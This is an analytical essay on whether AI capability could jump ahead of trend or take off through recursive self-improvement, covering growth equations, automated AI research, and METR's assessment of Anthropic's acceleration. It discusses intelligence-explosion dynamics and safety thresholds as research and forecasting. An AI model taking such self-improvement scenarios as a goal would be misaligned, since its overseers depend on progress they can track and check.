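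AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often cause jumps in value for money. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay much more for the better gun, so value for money would not. This reasoning works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and AI companies often do not know which skill is holding back a particular use.

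Human level is an obvious candidate for a threshold. To replace a driver, a car's software must be good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts, such as spotting bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. For example, drivers used computers to find their way long before cars could drive themselves.

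But AI Impacts concedes that people can't use some of AI's strengths in this way. If a computer reacts quickly but drives unsafely, a human driver can't make use of its speed. When AI gains the last missing skill, all the strengths that depended on it become useful at once. This is the most plausible argument for a jump without feedback, because it doesn't require an unknown algorithm. However, it mainly gives reason to expect jumps in what people can use AI for, which could happen while the ECI kept rising at 14 points a year.

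### "Emergent" abilities

In the early 2020s, language models also appeared to jump ahead of trend. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

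*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to the way answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a mark only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

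When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores of models from the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

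Later work showed that scoring rules do not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules.

Partial credit helps a forecaster see progress before it shows up in the usual score. But it doesn't make a nearly correct sum more useful to an accountant, who would still see the ability appear suddenly.

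### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose much faster in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them. People can solve every environment. When the test launched in March, the best frontier model available scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

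On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The foundation had run the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages its context, the information available to it at each step. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

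By Epoch's formula, if ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 28 ECI points, or two years of progress at the recent rate. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, which came from changing only the harness, would take another 30 points. A different slope would change both numbers in the same proportion, so by this measure the new harness made slightly more difference than almost six months of new models.

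A better harness can still be a real advance, since people use models together with the software around them. But it may help with one kind of task and do little for others, so the higher score is weak evidence of a jump in general ability.

Astra's other results also show little sign of a general jump. Its ECI of 169 is 14 points above that of GPT-5.2 Pro, released nine months earlier. That gain exceeds the trend by only about three months' worth of progress. On OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, OpenAI reported a gain of only seven percentage points over GPT-5.6 Sol. A general jump should raise scores on many tests at once, so a step in a combined index, such as the one at Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, deserves more attention than a leap on any single test.

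The older technologies show a similar contrast between narrow and broad measures. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in trends that tracked a single product feature, such as the size of ships. In the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, it found two jumps in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate.

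## Could AI that does AI research set off a takeoff?

A takeoff needs a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call an extreme case, in which years of progress happen in months, an intelligence explosion. A technology can jump ahead of its trend without improving itself in this way.

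The loop in which AI helps build better AI already exists in a weak form. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. The paper's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A weak loop need not cause a takeoff, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips without setting one off. The loop has to be strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

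### The growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given capability. If A doubles, half the computing power is enough. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, while at λ = 0.5 it adds only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

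While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1.

With β = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last at r = 1.2 and about 23% more at r = 0.7. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

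| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 months | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 15 days | 16 hours | 1.1 years |

A doubling in 16 hours is unrealistic because one large training run can take three months, and the equation leaves out such delays. The equation also gives different speeds for the same r if β differs. With r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last.

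### Estimating r from history

If software (A) and research effort (R) have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. This follows from the equation, because software can keep growing at a steady rate only if the extra effort exactly cancels the extra difficulty.

Evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find is not enough to rule out a takeoff, as the history of computer chips shows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet over about four decades, density doubled roughly 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Although r was far above 1, chips had no takeoff, because people did most of the research.

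*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It relies heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) of how much research effort has improved software in the past, and concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress without more chips.

Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

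Those conditions are hard to meet. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, the pace rises tenfold only after software has become 100,000 times more efficient. At r = 1.9, a 13-fold improvement is enough. For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. At r = 1.2, software might reach its physical or mathematical limits before progress became very fast, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to those limits in its model.

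### When AI does only part of the research

Replacing R with A assumes that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the rest holds back the whole. Suppose AI does a share s of the work m times faster than people and the remaining work takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

If AI made half the work of research ten times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would go no more than twice as fast. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, research would go 5.3 times as fast.

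Partial automation also weakens the loop. If AI does half the work ten times faster, that half takes up only about 9% of the total time. Making the AI another 1% faster speeds up research by only 0.09%, so r would have to exceed 11 for faster AI alone to keep progress accelerating. For a takeoff, AI must therefore both keep taking over more of the work and get faster at the work it already does.

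AI is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research and development, at least by the company's own measurements. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of this work largely on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and that by August it did 26%. If AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research and development as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with other tasks and the company can move staff to the work that AI can't do.

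Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three co-authors in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause a takeoff, even if tasks that are hard to automate slow progress. But Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, a temporary growth spurt. AI may be very good at improving kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's calculations on a chip. But if those kernels run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, no researcher can do more than double that efficiency. Progress would speed up, which might look like the start of a takeoff, then slow once AI had exhausted the gains that were easy to find and test.

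### How far can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also need computing power (compute) to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. Even a million AI researchers would speed up research little if most of them had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

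How severe the problem is depends on how far labour can replace experiments. With more time to think, researchers can choose better experiments, run smaller ones and find mistakes before starting an expensive run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ%.

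A standard formula shows what is at stake. Let L be research labour and E be compute for experiments, both starting at 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so labour gets a weight of one third:

R = (⅓ L^ρ + ⅔ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes R = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3). The table gives research effort when labour grows and compute stays the same.

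| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 16 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise research effort by more than half, which rules out a takeoff on fixed hardware. At σ = 1, effort grows only with the cube root of labour, so a takeoff would need an r above 3, higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

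Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and a takeoff again needs only an r above 1.

This reply works if experiments can stay small. Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers may need larger tests as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce a takeoff. They add that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve those predictions.

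In the best-known attempt to measure σ, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how AI companies' mix of labour and compute changed with relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

Fixed hardware might also limit what better algorithms can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that training efficiency had improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas work mainly in ever larger training runs, they would eventually stop helping without more chips. However, researchers may have found such ideas because they expected more chips. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply could look for different ideas.

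In practice, the supply of chips can grow, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This second loop is slower than the software loop because companies need time to build factories and data centres, and it has separate limits on chips, power and money.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know exactly how people, AI and compute combine. They multiply three quantities:

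loop strength = r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software growth)

A result above 1 means that AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in chips or staff.

They estimate r at 1 because software efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, meaning that the ECI rises by 6.5 points when software becomes about 2.7 times more efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 if each ECI point adds about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to reach that strength, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

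To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

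Their numbers imply a loop strength of about 0.56. The result depends heavily on the inputs, as the next table shows. The table includes METR's survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | r | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR survey, low end) | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 times (METR survey, high end) | 1 | 0.28 |
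| 4 times (Anthropic survey) | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 times | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| 4 times | 1.9 | 1.07 |

The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People may misjudge their own productivity, and faster engineering does not speed up research by the same amount. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the gain had grown from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold even with r at 1.

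The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency has improved as much as tenfold a year. With research inputs still growing threefold, r would be about 2.1. But their threefold figure gives almost no weight to the compute used to run AI researchers, which has been growing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding internally had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research input is growing faster than they assume, r is lower.

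Naam, who found a large gap between benchmarks and real research, is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here, about what the lower half of METR's survey range implies. Replacing Anthropic's survey with METR's would remove most of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues.

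Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's internal research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts their 80% time horizon on this work at about 15 minutes, compared with the four hours he would expect from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI. He admits that the tasks differ from those in METR's tests.

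However, AI can speed up research without working alone for long. A researcher who supervises ten AI agents and corrects each one every 15 minutes may still get much more done. OpenAI's data therefore show that full automation is some way off, but they are weaker evidence of how much today's AI adds to research effort. The data also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress costs more. They use an economic model of the loop to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The history of chips shows that this finding alone can't establish whether r is above 1. The evidence against a takeoff would be strong if research effort had consistently grown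 faster than software efficiency.

Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. This is plausible given how fast companies are automating research. The gains may still not cross the threshold, because a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the loop while automation strengthens it.

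A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If companies keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate, the equation implies that the loop eventually multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − loop strength). A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and 0.8 makes it five times as fast. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. That speedup is compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself.

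### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the sceptics' estimates are too cautious, given AI's recent progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, OpenAI reported that AI had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel says the proof took 88 hours.

Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths as mathematics because both require researchers to try many ideas persistently and combine findings from different fields. Researchers can also check the results, which lets developers give AI thousands of rounds of practice. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and does not need nights or weekends off. Once it matches the best human researchers, he estimates that each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in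 a week as a human researcher.

Some direct evidence supports his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing what to try next is part of what researchers call taste, which many of them expected to be especially hard to automate.

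The comparison with mathematics is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new design for a language model works at full scale may take months on thousands of chips. Fifty times as much labour would raise research effort only 1.5-fold at σ = 0.5 and 3.7-fold at σ = 1. Some parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, do resemble mathematics because a researcher can measure the result at once, but gains in these parts may soon run out.

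AI also still fails at some ordinary research work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Debugging matters because a hidden mistake can waste an expensive experiment.

Another objection concerns the number of AI researchers rather than their speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel helps solve more problems in less time but helps much less with harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop. In the growth equation, this would mean a low λ.

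Historical estimates of r already include some of this loss, because human researchers also get in one another's way. But those estimates come from companies whose staff doubled or tripled each year. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. The old value of λ might not hold after such a large increase.

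If AI research turns out to be like mathematics, the result could still be a narrow takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Progress in coding, mathematics and algorithm design could accelerate while progress continued at its old pace in fields like medicine and management, which depend on slow feedback from the real world. Scores on coding and mathematics tests would show a break well before results in most other kinds of work.

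### What would settle the question?

The most useful missing number is σ, which measures how far labour can replace experiments. Existing estimates of r are mostly around or above 1, so they leave a takeoff possible. But a hundredfold increase in research labour would increase effort 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5, or 16-fold if σ is 2.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which an AI company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

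The survey might not settle much, because the difference it asks managers to judge is too small to judge reliably. According to the formula above, doubling labour raises research effort by 20% at σ = 0.5 and by 30% at σ = 2. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 1.4 at σ = 0.5 and by 3 at σ = 2, a difference that an experiment could detect much more easily. AI agents make such an experiment affordable. It should cover several model sizes, because the answer also depends on whether small tests can predict what works at the frontier.

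A better estimate of r would need figures that companies mostly keep private, including the compute behind models released since 2024 and how companies split their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. Its result would replace the weakest number in their calculation, the fourfold gain reported in a survey.

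### Sudden or gradual?

The automation will probably be gradual. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an earlier essay in the same newsletter as *Iron Makes Iron*, argues that it is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and has in some sense already begun. Crossing the threshold would not produce an immediate jump either. With r at 1.2 and β at 1, the first doubling after full automation would be only 13% shorter than the one before, a change that normal variation between models could hide.

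Research could still speed up sharply as automation nears completion. Suppose AI does its share of research 100 times faster than people. The formula for partial automation then gives an overall speedup of about 9 times when AI does 90% of the work, 50 times at 99%, and 100 times when it does everything. Automating the last few tasks would therefore speed up research far more than automating the first half, unless a shortage of compute kept the gains small.

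The time each cycle of AI improving AI takes also limits how abrupt a takeoff could be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If AI produced a new generation every three months, and successive generations were 2, 3, 4 and 5 times better than the one before, AI would improve 120-fold in the first year and, if the pattern continued, about 3,000-fold in the second.

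If every new generation had to be trained from scratch and training took three months, each pass through the loop would take at least about three months. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Until developers can complete the loop in much less than three months, even a strong takeoff would happen over several model releases rather than within days.

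## Has AI progress already sped up?

Frontier AI progress almost certainly sped up in 2024. A second speed-up probably began at Anthropic in about October 2025, but it is much harder to check because most of the evidence is inside the company. Both findings come from fitting lines to test scores, and it is easy to put too much trust in such fits.

### How to test for a change of slope

The analyst first fits one straight line to all the scores and adds up the squared errors, then does the same with a line that can bend once. The second line always fits at least as well, because the bend can be zero. The test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

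Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its scores on an index rise from 100 to 114 in the first year and to 142 in the second. The best straight line through the nine scores rises 21 points a year, typically misses by 2.3 points and never misses by more than 4. Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a typical error of about 2 points in a single score, so even a doubling of the pace could look like random error around a steady trend.

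A standard way to compare the two fits is

F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 3))

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared misses for the straight and bent lines, and n is the number of scores. The 3 counts the bent line's starting level, first slope and change of slope. If the index had never changed pace, F would exceed 6 only 5% of the time in this example. With the doubled pace and errors of 2 points, F is typically around 13, so the test usually finds the bend. With errors of 3 points it would miss the bend about half the time.

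Those odds hold only if the analyst chose the date of the bend in advance. Usually the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best. If tests at ten dates were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%.

A fairer test is to generate thousands of artificial series that follow one straight line with realistic errors, find the best bend in each, and count how many of those bends look as convincing as the one in the real data. Ho and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 38% for their own procedure, which shows why this step matters.

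### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both measures show that progress sped up, but the date and size of the change differ between them, so the existence of the break is better established than its size.

The April date also falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, the supposed cause of the speedup. The fitting method may explain the gap. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain in September, a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen earlier to reach the later scores.

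Later data provide the best confirmation. By November 2026, the old line was 26 points below the record. That gap is about four times the width of Epoch's interval for a single model, which is too large to be explained by noise and a lucky choice of date.

However, the frontier is the best score from any company, so it can speed up because one company does. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing after METR's November report in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that this is what happened. OpenAI's models improved about twice as fast after the break and took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but they also began improving about twice as fast in late 2025 and have since caught up.

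A combined measure can accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the leading companies' combined annual growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026.

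The same could now happen to the ECI record. If Anthropic keeps its lead and its faster pace, the record will rise faster than 14 points a year even without any new acceleration. Fable 5.2's score is six points above the trend line, which would fit that pattern, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The closest outside look at one company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

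Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

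METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two pieces and dividing the second slope by the first.

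METR put that ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team held this view.

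The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

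| Method | New pace compared with old |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 unsurprising) |

Models score close to 100% on many tests, which adds to the problem. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Under Epoch's formula, with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.6 points to a model's estimated capability, while a rise from 95% to 98% adds 4.5. A few errors in a test's answer key could therefore shift a strong model's estimate by months of progress, unless harder tests constrain it.

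### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state where its conclusions depended on this material, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

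Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis from Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

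His reason for secrecy is plausible, but secrecy protects the company's competitive position as well as public safety, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. They have some reason to trust METR. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Zvi adds that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding doesn't just repeat what METR already believed.

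Anthropic's earlier public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. According to Brinsa, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

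The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because companies attach safety rules to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

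### One step or a steeper line?

Taken alone, Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, on an otherwise unchanged trend. Zvi called this a valid reading of the public data but doubted it. In Anthropic's fit to its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, AECI rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. The later but less capable Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it.

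A single step of that size is too small to explain METR's result. It would raise Anthropic's gain over a year from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old pace, while METR estimates 1.9 times.

The order of the estimates also counts against a single step. A step's effect on the measured pace fades as later models follow the old slope, but the ratio was higher when METR added newer models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a ratio of 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributes its higher figure to the unreleased models it included.

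Those models are recent and few. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and suspects that each pair comes from the same original training. If so, the paired models provide less statistical evidence than the same number of separately trained models would.

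dprkay had an AI system redraw METR's chart in several ways. The data fitted quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one afterwards. That seems the most natural reading. It accepts the jump visible in the public record and explains why the internal models kept pulling away from the old line.

The new record is too short to give much confidence in any of these slopes. With four scores spread evenly over six months and typical errors of 2 points, the 95% interval for a yearly slope is about plus or minus 10 points. A measured pace of 29 points a year, roughly Anthropic's new trend, could therefore be as low as 19 or as high as 39. Seven scores over a full year would narrow the margin to about 4 points.

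A slow baseline could inflate the ratio too. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. If the new pace is 29 points a year, an old pace of 15 gives a ratio of 1.9, but an old pace of 20 gives only 1.45. The new pace is the same in both cases, but if 20 is the fairer baseline, much of the apparent acceleration would be a recovery from a slow period.

The evidence supports a speedup in Anthropic's progress on tests with checkable answers. A range of 1.3 to 2 times the earlier rate is easier to defend than any single figure.

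### What caused it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. If the 80% is right and Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, it would move at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution, assuming the effects of the different causes add up.

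One researcher interviewed by METR gave a believable account of how AI could help: people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. More staff and better tools arrived at the same time, so we can't use the benchmark record to separate their effects.

Staff estimates of their own productivity add little evidence of a speed-up. In informal Slack polls in October, where votes were cast by emoji, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response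 as negative.

Finished code can be counted without relying on how productive people feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but AI often writes longer code than a person would, so the true gain may be smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

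A rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. On this account, Anthropic was slower to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning and gained about as much when it did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's break, because they were not yet good enough. METR's finding on compute does not by itself rule this out, since a company can move chips to a better training method without adding chips any faster.

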